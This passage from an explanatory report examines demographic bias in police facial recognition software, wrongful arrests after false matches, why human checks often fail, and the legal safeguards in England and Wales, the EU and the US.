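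The pattern was similar for live recognition with NEC's software. Mansfield found no false alerts at 0.64 or above. At 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks past the camera. At the default of 0.60, it falsely matched seven, none of them White. The result was not statistically significant, but seven people are too few to rule out a real difference. The Met has said the study found no significant bias, but others dispute that reading, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

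The laboratory calculated that the mix of people whose pictures the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than bias in the algorithm does.

### The dispute over the police threshold

According to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the Cognitec algorithm's bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher match threshold. It reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

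The council's documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but said it had also damaged a "once effective tactic". Officers treat a match as a lead to investigate, and a lost lead may leave a violent offender unidentified. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Met's use of the technology, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches waste police time.

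The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't settle the argument for either side, because it doesn't show how many of the lost leads were correct. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same were true of police pictures, most of the lost leads would have been false. But a poor CCTV image also lowers the right person's score, so the higher threshold probably removed many correct matches too. The police could estimate how many by following up a sample of the leads that only the lower threshold produced.

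The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police now use. The Home Office did say that the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of test searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office says in its defence that trained officers check every result before anyone acts on it, but the laboratory did not test those checks. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias earlier.

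The problem may be partly due to the software's age. The database uses a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Is the replacement free of bias?

The government plans to replace the current algorithm with one from Idemia. In December 2025 the Home Office said that police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026, Biometric Update had reported that the Home Office considered it bias-free in independent testing and planned to make it available to police in 2027.

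In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), comparisons between different people never scored above 3,051 on the product's scale, and comparisons of the same person never scored below 3,981. With a threshold between those scores, the algorithm made no errors for any group. Idemia's algorithm did much better than Cognitec's on the same volunteers.

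Outside that range, results differed between demographic groups. At 2,010, the false match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though the gap between ethnic groups could have been due to chance. At 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

The test also included only 60 Black women, a small sample for so strong a claim. If one Black woman in 20 had a face that the algorithm tended to confuse with others, a random sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The Police National Database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so it contains many more lookalikes. If poor images again produced too few leads, forces would have the same reason as in 2024 to ask for a lower threshold.

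### From the laboratory to the street

A laboratory score is a good guide to which of two algorithms performs better on the same pictures. It can also show which groups will have more false matches as the threshold falls. It is a much weaker guide to how many errors a police force will make.

Mansfield's volunteers walked past real police cameras, and the detection rate varied with the conditions. The NEC software detected 83% of them on the most crowded day in London and 94% in Cardiff. On that crowded day it detected only 77% of people shorter than 170 cm, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view. In Cardiff, extreme heat broke the cameras, and their replacement recorded smaller faces at worse angles. The detection rate fell until the testers changed the settings and reran the video, which officers on the street could not have done.

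The volunteers' reference photographs were also only a day or two old, whereas a custody photograph may be many years old. For the retrospective tests, the photographers usually retook pictures that were blurred or showed someone with their eyes shut. Mansfield warned that the software might not do as well on poorer images, and recommended testing it on them. The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 tests of Cognitec and Idemia used the same good photographs.

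Corsight's live recognition software did much better in one test than in another. In the laboratory's test on the 2022 street videos, it detected 89% of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. When the Cambridge researchers sent actors past the Essex force's cameras, the force's Corsight system recognised 50.7% of them. The two tests may have used different versions and settings, but if the force had relied on the laboratory's figure, it would have expected its system to miss about one wanted person in nine rather than about half.

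## Why do human checks fail to prevent wrongful arrests?

Police forces usually tell officers to treat a facial recognition match as a lead and to check it before they arrest anyone. Britain's rules for the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary*, require users and investigators to compare the faces themselves and always look for other evidence. Several people may therefore examine a match before an arrest. Even so, police have arrested people who were hundreds of miles away when the crime happened.

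A human check is likely to catch a false match only if the reviewer has information the software lacked or can compare the two faces better than the software did. In many of the known wrongful arrests, the reviewers had neither advantage, or they had useful information and ignored it.

### From a search to a warrant

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Most of the public detail comes from ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), so it consists of his lawyers' allegations, not court findings.

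Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that police searched with these phone pictures instead of a clean copy of the video, which would have added glare and blur to an already poor image. Police in St. Louis had an even worse image when they arrested Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The Federation of American Scientists describes the picture in his case as a grainy shot of a hooded, partly hidden face.

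A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the McDonald's pictures through a statewide system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. He reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features." According to the complaint, he gave the investigating officer one name and one score, without saying how many other people the search had returned or how they had scored. If five other men had scored 92%, the officer would have had good reason to doubt the match.

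The officer called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls the officer saying he had the mugshot and the footage in front of him and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. His lawyers say the officer never checked the footage for a scar.

In January 2024 police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night. She wrote that she was 100% sure the man was Dillon. Police never showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later, an analyst searched number-plate camera records and found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. He could still have travelled in another car or avoided the cameras. But the manager had also described the man as a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone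 who lived 300 miles away.

The officer asked for a warrant more than six months later, and a judge signed it. The application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice. It left out the number-plate search, the "regular customer" description, the distance to Dillon's home, his denial and the poor quality of the image.

| Step | What happened | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Image | An officer photographed a screen | Nothing, and it probably lost detail |
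| Search | Software compared the face with millions of others | A resemblance |
| Sergeant's report | He passed on Dillon's name and the 93% figure | Nothing new |
| Investigator's comparison | He looked at the footage and Dillon's mugshot | Very little, since he was comparing the same face |
| Line-up | The manager chose Dillon | A little, from her memory of the man |
| Number-plate search | The cameras had recorded neither vehicle | Independent evidence in Dillon's favour |
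| Warrant | A judge read the officer's account | Nothing new, because the account left out the evidence in Dillon's favour |

Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. Police denied arresting him because of facial recognition alone. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police said two witnesses had picked out his photograph, though the complaint mentions only the manager. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office had run the search, said he would probably throw out any officer who brought him only a facial recognition match as grounds for an arrest.

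### Why a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

The manager had seen the man herself, but police had put Dillon in the line-up because software had found that he resembled that man, so her choice was not independent confirmation of the match.

The other five photographs in the line-up made the problem worse. Police fill a line-up with photographs of people they know to be innocent, called fillers, whom they choose to look like the suspect. Suppose a thief has a long face, deep-set eyes and a thin grey beard, and a search finds an innocent man with all three. Fillers chosen to resemble that man may have the beard and perhaps the long face, but they will probably look less like the thief than he does. A witness who remembers the thief well may therefore be especially likely to pick the innocent man.

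A witness's identification is weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up. If police instead include an innocent man because of an anonymous tip, and he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, she picks him 10% of the time. If they include him because software chose him from millions of faces, she picks him 50% of the time. Her choice is therefore seven times as likely with a guilty man as with an innocent one after a tip, but only 1.4 times as likely after a software search.

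| Chance that he is guilty before the line-up | After she picks him, if a tip led to him | After she picks him, if a face search led to him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 13% |
| 50% | 88% | 58% |

An officer who treats the two line-ups as equally strong will be far too confident in the second. Dillon's lawyers go slightly too far when they argue that the manager's choice merely repeated the match, because a witness may remember something the camera missed, such as a scar or a way of walking. A witness who rejects all six photographs also gives police a good reason to doubt the match. In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, however, the witness had seen the thief only on video, so she could add almost nothing.

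### Alvi Choudhury and the visual check

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, after a search of the Police National Database matched him to a CCTV image. Choudhury, who has a beard, told the Guardian that the burglar looked about ten years younger than him and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*.

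Alvi Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone assaulted him on a night out. The photograph was more than four years old by the time of the burglary. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Gould argues that officers made no allowance for Choudhury's age, ignored the distance and saw only a broad similarity between two Asian men. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and is bringing a claim against the police, so his account is not neutral.

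Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling. The force said officers had made their "own visual assessment" and that the technology "did not determine the arrest", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*.

The officers may have made the decision, as the force says, but they compared a CCTV image with a custody photograph, as the software had just done. The software had searched some 19 million photographs for a face like the burglar's, so the officers unsurprisingly saw a likeness too. The rules also required them to look for other evidence, and the force's reported defence does not mention any.

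That evidence was easy to find. Choudhury offered proof that he had been at work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police still held him, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report. He spent almost ten hours in custody. Gould says the officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed he was not the man in the picture. They could see him in person, which their colleagues could not do when they compared the photographs.

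### How well people compare strangers' faces

Most people easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph, which may make them overconfident about matching strangers' faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no better than students at a similar task. Some officers were very accurate, but their length of service did not explain why.

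Choosing from a candidate list is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used lists that real software had produced from a large database of passport photographs. Participants had to decide whether the person they were looking for was on the list and, if so, pick the right face. They were wrong more than half the time with adults' faces and more than 60% of the time with children's. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students.

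Lists of possible matches are hard to review because the software has already removed the easy cases. A search for a bearded man of 50 would not return a girl of 12, for example. The reviewer sees only the strangers whom the software found most similar to the person in the photo. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than the people checking it, and that its errors tend to occur in hard cases that people may be unable to correct.

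Knowing the software's answer also affects how people compare faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some pairs were labeled as already judged by a computer or a person to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by one step on the scale.

The volunteers were still examining the faces, since they told matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with or without labels. The labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. A "same person" label therefore works like a lower match threshold, and telling an officer to look harder may not help much.

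The label also had the same effect whether the volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person, even though they trusted people's ability less. So when one officer reviews a match and passes it to another, the first officer's "yes" can bias the second as much as a computer's would.

### Why a person can make an accurate system worse

*Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments testing whether people could correct a system that was right more than 90% of the time. Participants saw the system's decision on whether two faces matched, then gave their own. Seeing the system's decision made people more accurate than they had been alone, but on average they were still less accurate than the system alone.

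Participants lost accuracy both by overruling many of the system's correct verdicts and by accepting many of its wrong ones. In one test, the researchers made the system fail only on pairs of faces that people working alone judged with over 89% accuracy. Participants still often failed to correct it. They could probably have spotted many of these errors if they hadn't seen the system's answer first.

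In a follow-up by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks*, 160 people used a system that was right 95% of the time. Those who trusted automation more improved more, which makes sense with such an accurate system, but on average they too were less accurate than the system. A few people scored 100% with its help, so a human check can work if the right person does it.

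These experiments suggest that another look at the same two photographs is a weak safeguard, particularly if the person looking already knows what the software concluded. They do not mean that police should let software decide whom to arrest. The participants judged separate pairs of faces, and in a typical test about half the pairs show the same person. A database of millions of photographs may not include the culprit at all, so a system that does well on pairs can still give police an innocent person's name.

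### Trained examiners and super-recognisers

Some people compare faces much better than others. Forensic facial examiners learn to compare features such as ears, scars and the shape of the nose one at a time. Super-recognisers have an unusual natural ability with faces. In White, Dunn and colleagues' experiment, highly trained examiners beat both the passport officers and the students by 20 percentage points, but still made many errors. Dillon's lawyers put professional examiners' average error rate on simulated searches at about 30%, which is consistent with this result, although their complaint cites no source.

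Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared these groups in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs on a scale from "same person" to "different people". The researchers measured accuracy by how reliably someone gave higher ratings to matching pairs than to non-matching ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0.

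| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm | 0.96 |

The most accurate combination was one examiner and the best algorithm, which did better than two examiners together. But the examiners had up to three months to complete the test and made their judgements without seeing the algorithm's, which the researchers combined with theirs afterwards. An investigator who glances at two photographs after receiving a name and a score has neither advantage. Super-recognisers also varied a good deal in accuracy, so a police force cannot assume that everyone with the title is reliable.

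### How a lead turns into an identification

When people pass on a facial recognition match, the warning that it is only a lead can get lost. In 2019 and 2020 a woman impersonated customers at banks in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), report that the bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the impostor as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

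A single search seemed to have produced both an identification and a suspicious history. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked alike and obtained warrants without checking whether Williams had been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail.

Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky, where a man tried to cash a suspected fraudulent cheque in August 2024. A detective's search linked the man's face to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a different name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective somehow concluded that both were Osorio's. The detective swore that the photograph came from "investigative tools" and that he had compared it with the video himself. Osorio had been at work in Nebraska, and prosecutors dropped the case.

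The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution does not allow an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. The judge also saw good reason to think the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A judge who approves a warrant can check only what the officer discloses.

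Police in Fargo, North Dakota, make a different defence for requesting the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who then spent about six months in jail on a bank theft charge. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city says other agencies ran the searches and its own investigators also used other methods. It admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. If the other methods were just more comparisons of her face, they would have added little to the original match.

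In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know they were supposed to look for evidence beyond a facial recognition match. Some thought a match was evidence rather than intelligence, and some acted without making enough further enquiries. The inspectorate also found that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, and that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures that showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

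### Immigration officers and Mobile Fortify

American immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and compare them with government records. The officer has the person in front of him and can ask for documents, so he should be better able to catch a wrong match than a detective with a CCTV still, but only if he is willing to believe the documents over the app.

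In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) treated an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said ICE had told the committee that an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. This was Thompson's account, not a published rule. If officers follow it, they do the reverse of what police are usually instructed to do, because they let the match override independent evidence that might expose a mistake.

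404 Media reported in January 2026 that officers had scanned a woman twice with a facial recognition app during a raid in Oregon, and that the app had returned two different names, both wrong. An officer who scanned her only once would have seen one wrong name, with no conflicting result to suggest an error.

### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. In April, Yu and Wessler named 14 people who had been wrongfully arrested. Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in June, after news emerged that Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, had spent nearly three months in a Jacksonville jail.

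The dates explain only part of the difference, since Kimberlee Williams's case became public in April but most of the others on the ACLU's list were already known. The Federation may have used an older list or a stricter rule about which cases to include. Both figures are minimums, so they do not contradict each other. Even the count of 15 is probably too low, because Osorio is missing from both the ACLU's list and the cases named in Dillon's complaint.

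At least seven of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's list followed a line-up that included the person the software had wrongly matched. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs. Police also overlooked obvious differences. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Most of the people on the list are Black, though Dillon and Kimberlee Williams are white.

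A Washington Post investigation from January 2025 suggests that these lapses were not isolated. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the Post found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people with no evidence beyond a facial recognition match. The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests and found that police had failed to check alibis in six, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Some officers had described uncorroborated results as a "100% match".

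The Post could not establish how many people had been wrongly arrested nationwide. Few departments keep records of their searches, and prosecutors often do not have to tell defendants that software identified them. Someone with a weak alibi may never learn that a false match led police to him. In Britain, Big Brother Watch says the inspectors found that forces were not recording how they used retrospective searches, so people could become suspects without any record of why.

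These counts also cannot show what share of arrests are mistaken. New York police made 2,878 arrests after facial recognition searches in their first five years of using the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 15 known errors nationwide are few by comparison, but they mostly involve people who could prove they were somewhere else or looked plainly different, and nobody has checked the other arrests in the same way.

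## What safeguards govern police facial recognition?

When police arrested Porcha Woodruff in Detroit and Alvi Choudhury in Southampton, rules already required officers to look for evidence beyond a facial recognition match. Such rules apply only after the software has returned a match. Lawmakers can also decide who approves the software's use, what tests it must pass beforehand and who can stop its use. England and Wales, the European Union and the United States have made different choices on each point.

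| November 2026 | England and Wales, live use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises use | An officer in the same force | For live use, a judge or independent authority | Usually the police, though some states require a court order |
| What comes first | The force must look into possible bias, but no law sets a pass mark | From December 2027, suppliers must test accuracy and check for bias | No national test, though a few states set their own |
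| Who checks a match | A trained officer | From December 2027, two people, unless national law exempts the police | Depends on the state |
| Who can stop it | The force, a court or the data protection regulator | The authorising body, a court or a national regulator | The force, a court, a legislature or a city council |

### The Bridges ruling

No statute in England and Wales deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces use it under their general policing powers, and data protection, human rights and equality law limit how they do so. The courts have had to interpret those limits.

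Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with someone's private life only "in accordance with the law". Their rules must be public, and clear enough for people to foresee how the police might treat them. The rules must limit officers' choices, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which officer applies them.

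In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the South Wales rules failed this test. In a later case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain that the appeal court was concerned about who could be on a watchlist and where police could put the cameras. The force could list people it suspected of an offence or who were wanted on a warrant, and the court accepted those as objective criteria. But the force could also list "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean almost anyone. Its policies had no criteria for choosing locations.

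The rules must be stricter for more intrusive methods. The court considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping ordinary photographs on a database but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints or DNA. The cameras scan many people in whom the police have no interest. The system deletes those people's data almost instantly, before anyone can look at it, and the court called this deletion "crucial".

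Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. He was not on the watchlist and police had not stopped him, so the court considered the effect on him negligible. It added that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. This reasoning makes it hard to challenge a deployment on scale alone. The number of faces scanned would therefore add little to Big Brother Watch's complaint, reported by Biometric Update, that Hampshire's scanning of more than 400,000 faces for 26 arrests was "completely disproportionate".

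The appeal court also ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The force had never tried to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex, and it could not simply take the supplier's word. The duty is the closest thing in English law to a compulsory test for bias. It requires a force to investigate bias but does not set an acceptable level. Forces do not always investigate well. Essex Police's later assessment, for example, relied on tests of different software.

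### The case of Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo

In February 2024 a police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The human check worked to the extent that officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

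Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a claim against the Metropolitan Police in May 2024. The Met accepted that parts of its policy were unclear and published a new one that September. The claimants then withdrew their original claim under a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, and they challenged the new policy. The High Court therefore never decided whether the policy in force when police stopped Thompson was lawful.

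The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use live facial recognition. They argued that the new policy left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use it, in breach of Article 8 and of the rights to free expression and assembly. The court had to decide whether the policy prevented arbitrary decisions, meaning those based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

The policy lets police use the cameras in hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect important infrastructure or public events under threat, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Each of these three uses has its own rules about who can go on the watchlist. For every deployment, an authorising officer must also decide that the use is proportionate and consider whether it might deter people from protesting.

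The argument over location centred on crime hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or how fast crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its police district. Between a quarter and half of each district can therefore qualify, depending on how many hexagons are in the top quarter on both measures.

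The claimants said this allowed the Met to choose almost any busy area, and offered a mathematician's analysis as support. The court refused to admit the analysis because it concerned the policy's geographical reach rather than its lawfulness. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges accepted other evidence that some quiet places qualify and many busy ones do not. Busy places probably still qualify more often, because the score counts crimes without adjusting for the number of visitors.

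The claimants also objected that officers could identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which seemed to let them act on a hunch. The judges read the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience, which officers must apply within the policy's other criteria. They dismissed the claim in April 2026, concluding that the rules on purpose, watchlists and location together did not leave the decision to an individual officer's will.

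The court stressed that it was not ruling on the merits of facial recognition, and the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. The judgment therefore decided less than Met commissioner Mark Rowley suggested when he said, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, that it confirmed his force was using the technology "responsibly and with care". Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling also covers only one force's policy on live recognition, not the retrospective searches that led to Choudhury's arrest.

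### Five audits and 107 recommendations

Retrospective searches of stored images were also the weaker area when the ICO audited police forces' compliance. The forces, which all consented, were South Wales and Gwent (audited jointly), Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. *Facial recognition in policing*, the ICO's August 2026 report, found that forces had generally identified a lawful basis for using the technology and had avoided collecting more data than they needed for live deployments.

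The ICO made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Its most urgent concerns included senior oversight, staff training, record-keeping and the sources of the images that police search. It also told forces to check their systems' accuracy and reduce the risk of bias, six years after the Bridges ruling had made bias a legal concern. The ICO had not yet audited the Met, which has used live facial recognition for longer than most forces.

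The High Court ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping some old custody photographs, but forces have still not deleted them all. Biometric Update reports that Merseyside Police had avoided using facial recognition because about 300,000 of its photographs were overdue for deletion. A false match can make anyone in such a photograph a suspect, as happened to Choudhury.

The ICO raised concerns about the biased algorithm on the Police National Database. The Home Office and police chiefs responded with training, oversight reports, equality assessments and a plan to replace the algorithm, which forces could keep using in the meantime. The ICO reserved the right to take further action. Thames Valley Police has since acknowledged in writing to Choudhury that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest.

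### The government's plan for a new law

The government has conceded that the current rules need replacing. In January 2026, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation agreed in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* that the rules do not give the police enough confidence to use facial recognition, or the public enough confidence that police use it responsibly.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November in response to a public consultation, commits the government to a statute covering facial recognition and similar technologies. The statute would set specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use them. A single oversight body would take over and expand the work of the existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

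A Home Office announcement the same day, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gave more detail. Police would have to show that their use of the technology was proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, sex and race. The government would consult the new body when writing a legal code of practice.

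Some press reports describe the watchdog as able to pause deployments, but the Home Office says only that, "in extreme cases", the body could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a force. The force could presumably carry on until a judge ruled. The ICO can already issue an enforcement notice without going to court first, so the new power may be slower.

As of 17 November, the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill, which will contain these measures. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but was still waiting to see the bill. He asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

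Whether safeguards appear in statute or a code matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than a statute. Big Brother Watch objected that codes offer little legal accountability if police breach them, and that the plan protects faces far less than the law protects fingerprints and DNA. As a compromise, Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, had proposed that the statute set general rules and key safeguards, and that secondary legislation set detailed rules for particular uses.

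Police use is spreading in the meantime. By June 2026, 13 of 43 forces had deployed live facial recognition, and the government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans. Big Brother Watch wants the government to halt this expansion until the new safeguards exist.

### Immigration enforcement and independent approval

The Home Office also plans to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement". According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa or entered without permission. Reporters at Liberty Investigates and the Guardian described these as civil rather than criminal matters. The Met's policy already covers immigration offences, but this plan would extend live scanning to people who are not suspected of a crime.

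The Home Office said the biometrics commissioner would help oversee this use. Webster told Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him about the policy and that immigration enforcement was outside his remit.

In a joint statement in June 2026, twelve groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, called for a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each deployment in advance. Police would have to explain why they expected a particular person to be at the location and show that they had tried other ways of finding them. The groups would limit live facial recognition to threats to life, serious crime, and searches for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. They would ban it at protests, schools, places of worship, and polling stations.

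Such rules would prohibit much of what British police now do. Officers who set up a van in a crime hotspot usually have a long watchlist and no specific reason to expect any one person on it to pass by. The government rejects a limit based only on the seriousness of the crime and wants police to weigh seriousness with other factors, such as the scale of the deployment. Its announcement does not give judges or any other outside body a role in approving individual deployments.

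Measured public opinion depends partly on how the government collects it. Respondents to the consultation often wanted police to use facial recognition only in exceptional cases, but people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a consultation. The government also commissioned a representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The ICO's research found support for police facial recognition, provided it is accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy.

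### The EU's AI Act

The twelve groups' proposals resemble the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 5 bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism; and to look for a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

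The EU's exceptions allow police to use live facial recognition to look for suspects in crimes such as murder, rape, and organised or armed robbery, but not ordinary theft. The Met, by contrast, can put a suspected thief on a watchlist for a theft hotspot. Even under an exception, EU police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for, so a watchlist of thousands of people wanted for different offences would be hard to justify.

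Police must also get approval for each use from a judge or from an independent authority whose decision binds them. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the results. An EU country must pass a law before its police can use any exceptions, and it may choose stricter rules or allow no exceptions.

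These limits have applied since February 2025, as has a rule that police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based on a live match alone. The rules on checking matches and on retrospective searches are among the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The postponed duties also require suppliers to test accuracy and examine their training data for bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply.

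Under the best-known safeguard, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But the rule does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt the officers whose mistakes are most likely to lead to detention. The article also has no rule on whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer, and experiments suggest that knowing it could weaken the second check.

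Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches for a suspect or convicted person. Police must ask a judge or an administrative authority for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. Each search must be linked to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person, and police may not rely on a match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

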